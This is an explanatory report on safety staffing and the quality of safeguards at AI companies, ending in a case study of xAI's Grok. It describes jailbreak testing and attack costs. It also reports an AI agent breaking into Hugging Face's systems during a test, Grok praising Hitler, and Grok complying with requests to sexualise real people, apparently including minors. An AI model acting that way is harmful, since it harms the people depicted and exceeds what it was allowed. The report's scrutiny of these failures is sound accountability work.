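# Safety reputation and product safety at AI companies: whether safety staffing shows in the quality of releases

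## What safety teams do and how the quality of a release can be judged

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI develop large AI models and sell access to them through chatbots, coding tools and programming interfaces. A model that can write software or explain biochemistry can also help someone break into a network or make a weapon, and a chatbot can harm the person who confides in it. To stop released models from causing harm, each company uses safeguards such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring of use and account bans. Each company also publishes a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangers it tests for, what protections each level of danger requires and who decides on release.

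Outsiders tend to judge these companies on safety by their missions, research papers and frameworks, while users experience the safeguards in the products. A company could have a good reputation for safety and poor safeguards, or the reverse, and it isn't obvious how much either depends on the size, authority and deadlines of its safety teams.

Safeguards are partly separate from the model. In September 2026 Anthropic released one set of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, with extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which relaxes some of them for vetted customers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by when developers apply them. Developers add some during training, such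 as teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. They place others around the product, such as classifiers, which are separate models that block inputs or outputs they flag as harmful. Monitoring continues after release. Developers use several layers because each one can fail, and they hope the next will catch what the last one missed.

### Four jobs under one name

"Safety team" can mean people doing quite different work.

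Some safety teams research how to understand and control models more capable than today's. Anthropic's Alignment Science team, one of several listed in the company's *Transparency Hub* (2025), is one example. It mostly produces papers, which may take years to affect a product, if they ever do.

Others run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with, say, biological weapons or cyberattacks. They measure these dangers, but someone else has to reduce them.

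Product safety engineering is the work of building, testing and maintaining the safeguards of a product in use. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives a good first-hand account of it. The company's Safeguards team combines specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team writes the usage rules, advises the people who train the model, tests the model before launch, runs classifiers over trillions of words and word fragments, and warns or bans abusive accounts. A recruiting post for the team, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, describes its focus as "present day and near future harms".

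Finally, governance staff write the safety framework, assemble the evidence on a model and advise whoever approves its release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, reviews the company's accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm.

Safety research and the work of building safeguards overlap. Anthropic, for example, has a small research team for safeguards, which studies jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) alongside the larger organisation that builds and runs the defences. The distinction still matters when counting safety staff, because a company could double its alignment researchers without adding anyone who can retune a classifier the week before launch.

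### From trained model to launch

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) documents an unusual amount of what happened to one model before its release as GPT-6 Astra.

Developers start testing a model before training ends, using snapshots saved along the way. Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. OpenAI gave Astra a benchmark on turning known software flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100%. The result was hard to interpret because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into complete attacks. Staff numbers first matter at this stage, because rerunning an old benchmark takes little effort, but replacing one that is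 no longer informative takes people who know the field.

Next, the company compares the results with its framework. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the first model it placed at that level. Its framework then requires safeguards during development as well as before release, since a model can do damage in internal deployment (use by the company's own staff and systems) before customers use it. Decision power matters at this step because someone has to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and doing so delays the company's work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve companies' frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Applying these conditions still takes judgement because, as Bengio and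 colleagues point out, companies lack clear methods for defining acceptable risk and for deciding which protections a given capability requires.

Safety teams then build safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI strengthened trained refusals, improved its monitoring of suspicious accounts and added classifiers that watch the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Meanwhile, in red teaming, people or programs try to make the model or its safeguards fail. Engineers fix what they find, and the team reruns old attacks to check that earlier fixes still hold before starting another round. Staff and computing power determine how much each round covers, and the number of rounds depends on the launch date.

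OpenAI reports that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test protections. It had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. If the release date had been fixed, the same engineers would have had to test less or release the model with known weaknesses.

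Before launch the company writes a system card, its report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the tests for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, but it also considered outside testers' findings when deciding whether to launch. A company can also launch a model with restrictions. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and it warned other users that safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Restricting access lets a company stay closer to its planned launch date while some safeguards are unfinished.

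Work on the safeguards continues after release, so some staff have to stay on it instead of moving to the next launch. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that investigates real misuse, bans the accounts involved and uses what it learns to improve the defences.

### Inputs, process and outcomes

People, computing power and days of testing are inputs. Process measures record whether the company ran a test, hired outside evaluators or published a system card. Outcome measures record how the safeguards performed. They include the share of attacks that succeed, the expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests), the rate of wrongful refusals (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks), and the incidents and withdrawals that follow a launch.

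A safety process can look good even when it barely changes outcomes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports tests of seven safeguards against fluently written attacks. With no defence, 74% of attacks succeeded. Only a guard model, a separate model used for screening, cut that rate substantially, to 3%. Five of the seven safeguards left it within the margin of error of 74%. A developer could list any of those five in its system card without having made the product measurably harder to attack in this way.

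How long experts take to get past a model's safeguards is more informative than whether they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests leading models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. Testers got past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

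In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran identical attacks against four models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates $58 for an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested, and $24 for one in cybersecurity alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also broke for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one using this method would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI calls its figures optimistic because they assume an attacker who makes little effort, and a skilled one would probably find many more vulnerabilities.

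Outcome figures from different testers are hard to compare. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes an Anthropic defence, instead counts a high-risk vulnerability when an attack gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as good as the answer a model without safeguards would give. Results also depend on what the tester attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything FAR.AI tried, but on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks it refused only 59% of requests, compared with 91.5% for Astra. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI was measuring the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI was attacking the whole product, including its classifiers. As FAR.AI complains, labs have usually compared a model with its own predecessor, which shows improvement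 but not how the company compares with its competitors.

### What a safety reputation rests on

A company usually earns a reputation for safety through its stated mission, its published research, the detail of its safety framework and system cards, its leaders' warnings about AI, and its willingness to let outsiders test its models. These are inputs and process, and they probably count for so much because outsiders can see them.

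The most systematic attempt to grade companies, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), also mostly measures disclosure and process rather than outcomes. Its panel of outside experts gave Anthropic the top grade, a C+. Of its 37 indicators, ten concern information sharing and 18 cover risk assessment, frameworks, governance and preparation for extreme risks. The remaining nine, under "Current Harms", include four groups of safety benchmarks and a record of major incidents, which measure outcomes, as well as policies such as those on watermarking and military use. The institute relies mainly on public information, can't independently verify companies' claims, and treats benchmark scores as a floor. It also calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

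Companies may not know how well their own safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD study of 20 organisations in which few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. A true statement in a system card can also mislead if it covers only the best-defended topic. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a UK AI Security Institute researcher explained that a model can look robust in its card and then, soon after launch, produce toxic output that people post online, because the company invested much more in blocking some kinds of misuse than others.

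### A filter makes two kinds of mistake

Suppose users send a chatbot one million harmful requests and 100 million harmless ones. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests lets 10,000 through. If it also blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones, it refuses 500,000 of them. These numbers are invented, but product teams face the same kind of calculation.

| Case | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked | Share of all blocks that are mistakes |
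|---|---|---|---|
| The filter above | 10,000 | 500,000 | 34% |
| A looser setting: catches 98%, wrongly refuses 0.25% | 20,000 | 250,000 | 20% |
| The original filter, but only 10,000 harmful requests | 100 | 500,000 | 98% |

Loosening the filter lets through 250,000 more requests from legitimate users, but it also doubles the number of harmful requests that get through. In the last row, harmful requests are rare, as requests for help with a biological weapon presumably are, so nearly everyone the filter blocks is a legitimate user.

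Not all of the 10,000 requests that get through cause harm, because the model may still refuse or give a useless answer. But attackers retry. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak doesn't have to rely on chance. A block rate therefore can't replace expert hours or attack success as a measure.

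Wrongful refusals have a cost too. A security engineer whose work keeps stopping will complain or switch to a competitor, and managers will press the team to loosen the filter. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent blocked requests to an older model instead of refusing outright. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback, and still describes the filters as quite sensitive and potentially frustrating. (The other sessions, up to 5%, aren't a wrongful-refusal rate, since some of those blocks were correct.)

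Changing how strict a filter is reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better filter, which takes more examples, more testing and often more computing power. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin while it continued to improve its classifiers, and accepted that they would block some benign uses. A shortage of engineers or time can therefore lead to a cautious product that annoys people rather than to successful attacks, and anyone who looks only at jailbreaks will miss it.

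### What would show that staffing matters

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests the top AI companies' safeguards by posing as attackers, comes closest to a direct answer. It judges that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into developing, testing and deploying them. It also checked whether more capable models are harder to attack, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. But effort and resources aren't the same as headcount, and the institute doesn't compare its results with staffing figures.

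A proper test of whether safety staffing affects release quality would need staffing that varies, either between companies or within one company over time. The count should cover only people who work on the product's safeguards, in full-time equivalents (two half-time workers make one), because including researchers on future systems would blur any effect. The test would also need results that are comparable across releases, with the same outside testers running the same attacks and wrongful refusals measured as well. FAR.AI's leaderboard provides comparable attack results but not wrongful refusals, and it covers four models at one point in time, which is far too few to separate the effect of staffing from the other differences between the four companies.

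Companies also differ in many ways besides safety staffing. A rich company can afford both more safety engineers and more computing power for classifiers. A company with a more dangerous model has reason to hire more safety staff, but it also attracts more attackers. One that hires after a scandal will look well staffed while its defences are still poor, so the timing of hiring matters as much as the number of staff. The most useful comparisons would follow one company before and after a staff cut, a hiring wave or a change in its launch schedule, with other things roughly constant.

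Comparisons within a single model also help. The UK AI Security Institute found that a model's safeguards against biological misuse could take much longer to break than the same model's safeguards against other harms. The company, its total headcount and the launch date are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the gap, but where the company directed its effort can partly explain it. The institute adds that biological misuse may be easier to block because fewer legitimate requests resemble it.

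## How many people work on safety at AI companies

Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) estimates how many people at the leading AI companies focus on making the technology safe. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short digest of the column, reports that roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, work full-time on safety.

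These figures are second-hand, and Olson calls the result "a rough estimate". Mentat adds that Olson doesn't disclose a counting method or define a safety role. The 3.4% may well be the right order of magnitude, but it can't support an argument that depends on whether the true share is 3% or 6%.

An average over four companies also hides how much they differ. Mentat mentions reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those reports use Olson's definition, which isn't clear, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. Even if all 170 worked at Anthropic, they would make up only 8.5% of its staff, based on the total Olson (2026) had given a month earlier in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*. Google DeepMind has safety staff too, so on these assumptions Anthropic's share is lower.

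### Who counts as safety staff

A narrower definition gives much smaller numbers. In September 2025 a researcher estimated that the whole AI safety field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The technical total included 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had another ten governance staff each. The estimate did not include xAI. The figures are informed guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

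Other people in the field objected that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked too low. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another, from a university centre on the list, put its technical safety staff at 18 rather than the estimated ten. A third noticed that the author revised the figures for past years upward with each new edition, and suggested that the true total for 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher than the estimate. The author replied that the company figures covered only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and conceded that many other employees might do safety work some of the time.

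The figure of 15 people for OpenAI looks the least plausible of the three. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies for its December 2025 index, OpenAI listed seven safety subteams and projects, from interpretability to dangerous-capability evaluations. That would leave about two people for each.

The table divides several versions of the count by the same 11,000 employees.

| People included | Safety staff | Share of 11,000 employees |
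|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2025 estimate | 85 | 0.8% |
| The same, plus governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 105 | 1.0% |
| The first row doubled, in case the critics are right | 170 | 1.5% |
| Olson's count, which also includes xAI | 373 | 3.4% |

The comparison is rough because the estimates are six months apart and the 11,000 includes xAI's employees in every row. But hiring over six months is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, most of which probably comes from the definition of safety work.

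Both counts combine product safety engineers with researchers who study future systems, so a company could make its products safer by moving people from research to safeguards without raising either count.

Part-time work causes a similar problem. If 100 engineers who train a model each spend one day a week on its refusals, they do 20 full-time equivalents of product safety work. A count of people on safety teams would find none of it. A company that spreads the work through its product teams will therefore look worse on paper than one that puts the same work in a separate department. (It may also be worse in practice, if the engineers drop that one day a week whenever a launch is close. But a headcount can't tell the two situations apart.)

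### What the companies answered when asked

In its survey, the institute asked each company to name every team that focuses mainly on technical safety, and to distinguish work on immediate product safety from research on future systems. It also asked for the approximate number of full-time equivalent technical staff, counting each person once, under their main team. Complete answers would have supplied most of the staffing data needed to compare the companies properly.

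In December 2025 OpenAI described several teams under two leaders, one responsible for safety systems and the other for alignment. Anthropic listed its work on alignment science, interpretability, red teaming and safeguards. Neither company gave a headcount. xAI and Google DeepMind returned the survey but appear to have left this question blank.

When the Future of Life Institute asked again for its July 2026 edition, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no headcounts. OpenAI added a team called Preparedness to its list, Anthropic named much the same teams as before, and Meta, which had not taken part in December, named two. Google DeepMind again seems to have left the question blank, and xAI did not return the survey.

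Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, supplied figures. It reported 20 to 30 people in December and "10+" in July, but the two figures cover different teams. The December figure combined the company's evaluation, safety and post-training teams, and Z.ai declined to say what the three teams worked on. Post-training turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and much of it has little to do with safety. The July figure covered only the Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention and classifiers. Because the teams differ and "10+" has no upper limit, the figures don't show whether Z.ai's safety staff shrank, grew or stayed the same.

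The larger companies presumably know roughly how many people are on their safety teams. OpenAI wrote several paragraphs answering other questions, including one about how it monitors models in internal deployment. The survey answers don't give a reason for leaving out headcounts, but the companies may regard them as commercially sensitive or expect them to look small next to their total staff.

Some safety work takes a minimum number of people, however small the company. Z.ai also reported in July that it had an emergency plan for AI safety incidents, with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. Keeping one person at a desk for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A team of two or three can't fill such a post by itself, and a team of ten would have to spend more than 40% of its working time on it.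 Companies can reduce the burden by keeping people on call at home or borrowing them from other departments, and OpenAI describes on-call rotations across several functions.

### Sales hiring and the size of the company

The share of staff who work on safety also depends on how many people a company employs in other roles. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson sorted the open positions on AI companies' careers pages by type of work for *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), their study for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Sales and related work made up 31% of open positions at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

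The job postings give some indication of where the companies are growing, but not much about safety staffing. Denain and Hutcheson give no figure for safety roles, some of which would fall under research and others under engineering. They also warn that postings show the jobs a company wants to fill, not its current staff. One listing might lead to ten hires or none.

A company's safety team can grow while its share of staff falls, if the company hires faster in other areas. For example, a hypothetical company with 2,000 employees, 100 of them working on safety, hires 1,000 more people and assigns 20 of them to safety. The safety share drops from 5% to 4%, although the team has grown by 20%. Whether the company's products become safer depends on how much the team's workload has grown.

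The amount of safety work seems to be growing fast. Denain and Hutcheson found that jobs helping customers adopt AI rose from 5% to 11% of open positions at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Each new business customer may use a model in ways that the safety team never tested. Olson reports that Anthropic says it launched more than 30 products and features in January 2026. For judging the quality of releases, safety staff per launch may be a better measure than safety staff per employee, but launches would need to be weighted because otherwise a new button would count as much as a new model.

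Company boundaries also distort the share of staff who work on safety. Google's existing sales organisation sells Gemini, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, so Google DeepMind needs few salespeople of its own, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's salespeople count towards their companies' totals. Some of the people who protect Google's AI products probably also work outside Google DeepMind, so a count of DeepMind's safety staff would miss them. xAI had 27 open positions for people who produce and label training data, work that its competitors tend to outsource. Each hire lowers xAI's safety share without changing its safeguards.

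### Computing power and research papers

Safety teams also need computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be used over four years.

Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

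The pledge covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had as of July 2023, so it was less generous than it sounded. If OpenAI's total had later grown fivefold, the pledged amount would have been 4% of the new total. Superalignment also worked on future systems, so even full funding might not have visibly changed ChatGPT's safeguards in 2024. The episode is better evidence of the team's standing inside the company, because a public promise to a team led by a co-founder apparently did not secure the resources. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only after people had left.

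Published research offers another way to estimate safety effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, and a statistical model then tracked the safety share over time. The method is easy to apply and treats the three companies alike. But a title doesn't show how many people worked on a project or for how long, and the 59 OpenAI posts are spread over ten years. More importantly, an engineer who spends a month reducing wrongful refusals usually doesn't publish a paper about it. A publication count therefore mostly measures the work that already earns a company its safety reputation.

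### Team sizes beside safety grades

The AI Safety Index is the obvious comparison for these numbers. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave seven outside experts the evidence it had collected up to June 3. The experts graded companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, using absolute standards instead of ranking the companies against one another. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains into an overall score, so Current Harms, the domain closest to product safety, makes up one sixth of that score.

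| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Current Harms, December 2025 | Current Harms, July 2026 | Safety staff, from any source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | 40 in the 2025 estimate |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C- | C | 15 in the 2025 estimate; about 200 in later reports |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C | C | 30 in the 2025 estimate; one critic said more than 40 |
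| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | 5 in the 2025 estimate |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D | C- | 20 to 30, then "10+", by its own account |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D+ | C- | No figure |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F | F | Reports of two or three |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | D+ | D- | No figure |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | No figure |

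The letter grades make some small differences look larger than they are. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 required for a C+. The institute's July text still lists it as a C+ in one place. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether gaps this small are larger than the disagreement among reviewers.

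A company can do better overall and worse on Current Harms, or the reverse. Meta rose to fourth place overall, helped by a more detailed safety framework and more testing, while its Current Harms grade fell from D+ to D-. One reviewer cited its record on children's safety, including a jury finding that cost the company $375 million. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework and scored D- overall, but both got a C- for Current Harms, well above Meta. This is some evidence that companies with better safety documents don't always have safer products. The changes since December are weak evidence, though, because the institute added major incidents and military use to the Current Harms domain in July, and the panel's membership also changed.

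Among the three companies with a 2026 figure for their safety staff, reported or self-declared, those with larger teams got better Current Harms grades in July. xAI, with two or three people, got an F, Z.ai, with at least ten, got a C-, and OpenAI, with about 200, got a C.

But three companies can be ranked in only six ways, so chance alone would produce this order one time in six. With three data points, a correlation coefficient, which ranges from -1 to 1, must exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. The order also depends on which staff counts are used. With the 2025 estimate of 15 people at OpenAI and Z.ai's December answer of 20 to 30, Z.ai has the larger team but the lower December grade. Z.ai's Current Harms grade also went up even though the number of staff it reported went down.

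Even if all nine companies in the index published comparable headcounts, the correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to pass the same test. A study would need about 29 companies, more than three times as many as the institute grades, to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5.

Another problem with the overall grades is that they already partly reflect staffing. Reviewers slightly raised the Safety Frameworks grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud because both have dedicated safety teams, and the institute faults xAI for showing no evidence of a meaningful one. If companies with larger safety teams had better overall grades, that would be partly because the panel gives credit for having a team. The Current Harms grade is less affected because none of its nine indicators concerns staffing.

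## xAI's Grok: a safety team of two or three people

xAI has the smallest safety team that anyone has reported at a leading AI company, and an F in the AI Safety Index. A link between staffing and the quality of releases should be easier to see there than anywhere else. Its founder, Elon Musk, is also one of the best-known people to have warned about AI. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, recounts that Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and has campaigned for stricter regulation. When Musk set up xAI in 2023, he described it as a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

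### Grok 4 without a system card

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card. The company had not joined the voluntary commitments on safety reports that several competitors made at the White House in 2023. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it did promise to disclose what its models can do and to be open about its risk assessments. xAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed. One appeared more than a month after the launch, according to The Verge's *Under Musk, the Grok disaster was inevitable*.

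xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on the model, but he gave no results. Outsiders couldn't judge whether the tests were any good or whether the model needed stronger safeguards. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called it "reckless" to omit the report. Google and OpenAI had also released models before publishing their system cards, but both had published some safety information for most of their strongest models.

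About a week before Nolan's article, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised. When users later asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found jokes about the incident and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the new ones. Both faults appeared in response to ordinary questions, so a few more testers might well have found them before launch.

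### Looser rules on sexual content

The most detailed account of safety work at xAI is a Washington Post investigation from February 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. It draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, Musk's social network. The reporters also spoke to several people familiar with Musk's thinking. Some of these sources remained anonymous because they feared professional retribution. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the reporters' detailed questions.

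Three of the sources said xAI had originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's outputs, so that the model wouldn't learn to produce it. Two said the rule had changed by the summer of 2025. One person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. This person had often seen users ask Grok to "undress" someone since that spring, and estimated that it complied about 90% of the time.

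The change seems to have been part of a push to attract and keep users. Two sources said Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. xAI also released an anime-style companion called Ani, which was instructed to be possessive, jealous and sexual. Some of this was public months before the scandal. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire* (2025) summarises a Business Insider investigation from that September, which found that xAI had built "sexy" and "unhinged" modes into Grok. The investigation was based on accounts from more than 30 current and former workers.

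### Who worked on safety

According to two of the Post's sources, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. Others have since repeated the figure, sometimes overstating how well it is sourced. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) attributes it to internal documents, although the Post attributes it to two unnamed insiders. Their accounts are reasonable evidence that the team was tiny, especially since xAI had a chance to correct them and didn't.

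The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build cyberweapons. Preventing sexualised images may not have been part of its job. The Post reports that a small group of senior leaders held other key responsibilities and oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. Three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving, shortly before xAI made its image-editing tools available to everyone on X.

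X had its own safety staff, which it had cut heavily after Musk bought the company in 2022. Two sources said that these teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. Their filters weren't ready for such images, because X typically found child sexual abuse material by comparing images with a database of known illegal ones, and a newly edited photo wouldn't match any of them.

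### Millions of images in eleven days

In December 2025 xAI merged its editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could reply to a stranger's photo, tag Grok and ask it to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. People had been doing this on a smaller scale since the summer, and one post about it in June had more than 27 million views, but it became a craze around the new year.

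Several groups tried to measure how many explicit images Grok was generating. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a study in which the research group AI Forensics sampled posts on X. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated the total number of images, and Bloomberg reported an hourly rate.

| Estimate by | Period | What it measured | Result |
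|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images in a study of 50,000 posts | 53% showed people in "minimal attire" |
| Bloomberg | Early January | Sexually suggestive or "undressed" images | Nearly 6,700 an hour |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images | About 3 million, or roughly 11,400 an hour |

The last two rates differ by a factor of 1.7, but they cover different hours and probably use different definitions. Images described as "minimal attire" or "sexualised" aren't necessarily illegal, and some users will have edited pictures of themselves or of invented people. But even if the larger estimate is several times too high, Grok was producing these images on a very large scale.

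The Center for Countering Digital Hate also estimated that 23,000 of the images appeared to depict children, one every 41 seconds. Vergnolle describes them as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which goes further than the estimate, because the centre extrapolated its figure and judged age from appearance. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement and the centre's estimate could both be true, because an image can sexualise a child without showing nudity.

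Musk also said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts led to something unexpected, xAI fixed the bug immediately. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Asking for a bikini in plain words isn't hacking, and if the worker's estimate of 90% is even roughly right, Grok normally complied for months.

### Common Sense Media's test

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) gives a broader view of Grok's safeguards than the image counts. Testers from the children's media nonprofit set up accounts for users aged 13 to 17. Between November 2025 and 22 January 2026, they tried Grok's app, website and X account, with free and paid plans. They tested text, voice, images, video and AI companions, with the app's Kids Mode on and off. They avoided sophisticated jailbreaks that most teenagers couldn't use.

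Common Sense Media rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". The website didn't check ages, and the app accepted any age a user typed in. With Kids Mode on, Grok still used sexually violent language and explained dangerous ideas in detail. "Good Rudi", a red panda and the only companion offered to minors, started replying in adult companions' voices during long conversations and gave access to erotic roleplay. When testers raised mental health problems, Grok responded appropriately only to the most explicit statements about self-harm.

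Testers who look for failures will find more than a typical teenager would, so the assessment doesn't measure how often ordinary use goes wrong. It also relies partly on press reports for the scale of the image scandal. But the testers found failures in several separate features without any clever attack, so the failures are unlikely to have come from one bug or one determined group of abusers.

### Restrictions, replies and investigations

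According to Computer Weekly, the British communications regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. By 9 January xAI had limited image generation to paying subscribers, which critics described as charging for abuse. On 15 January, X said it would stop users from putting real people in revealing clothes in places where such images are illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app.

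The restrictions didn't work well. Common Sense Media found on 15 January that it was still relatively easy to get revealing deepfakes from a free account. Users got around the limits with less direct wording or a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Siddiqui and colleagues found that people in the United States could still make such images in the Grok app. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit AI-made content on Grok.

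Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported one by California's attorney general two days later. The European Commission and the UK's data protection regulator later opened their own investigations. In a joint letter, 35 attorneys general from US states and territories demanded changes that included letting X users decide whether Grok can edit their content, according to the DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*.

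Nearly a year later, the main European cases are still open. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported in October that Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law. Ofcom had narrowed its investigation to illegal content and complaints after X fixed a fault in its age checks. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the European Commission's investigation as undecided. European law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far had assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

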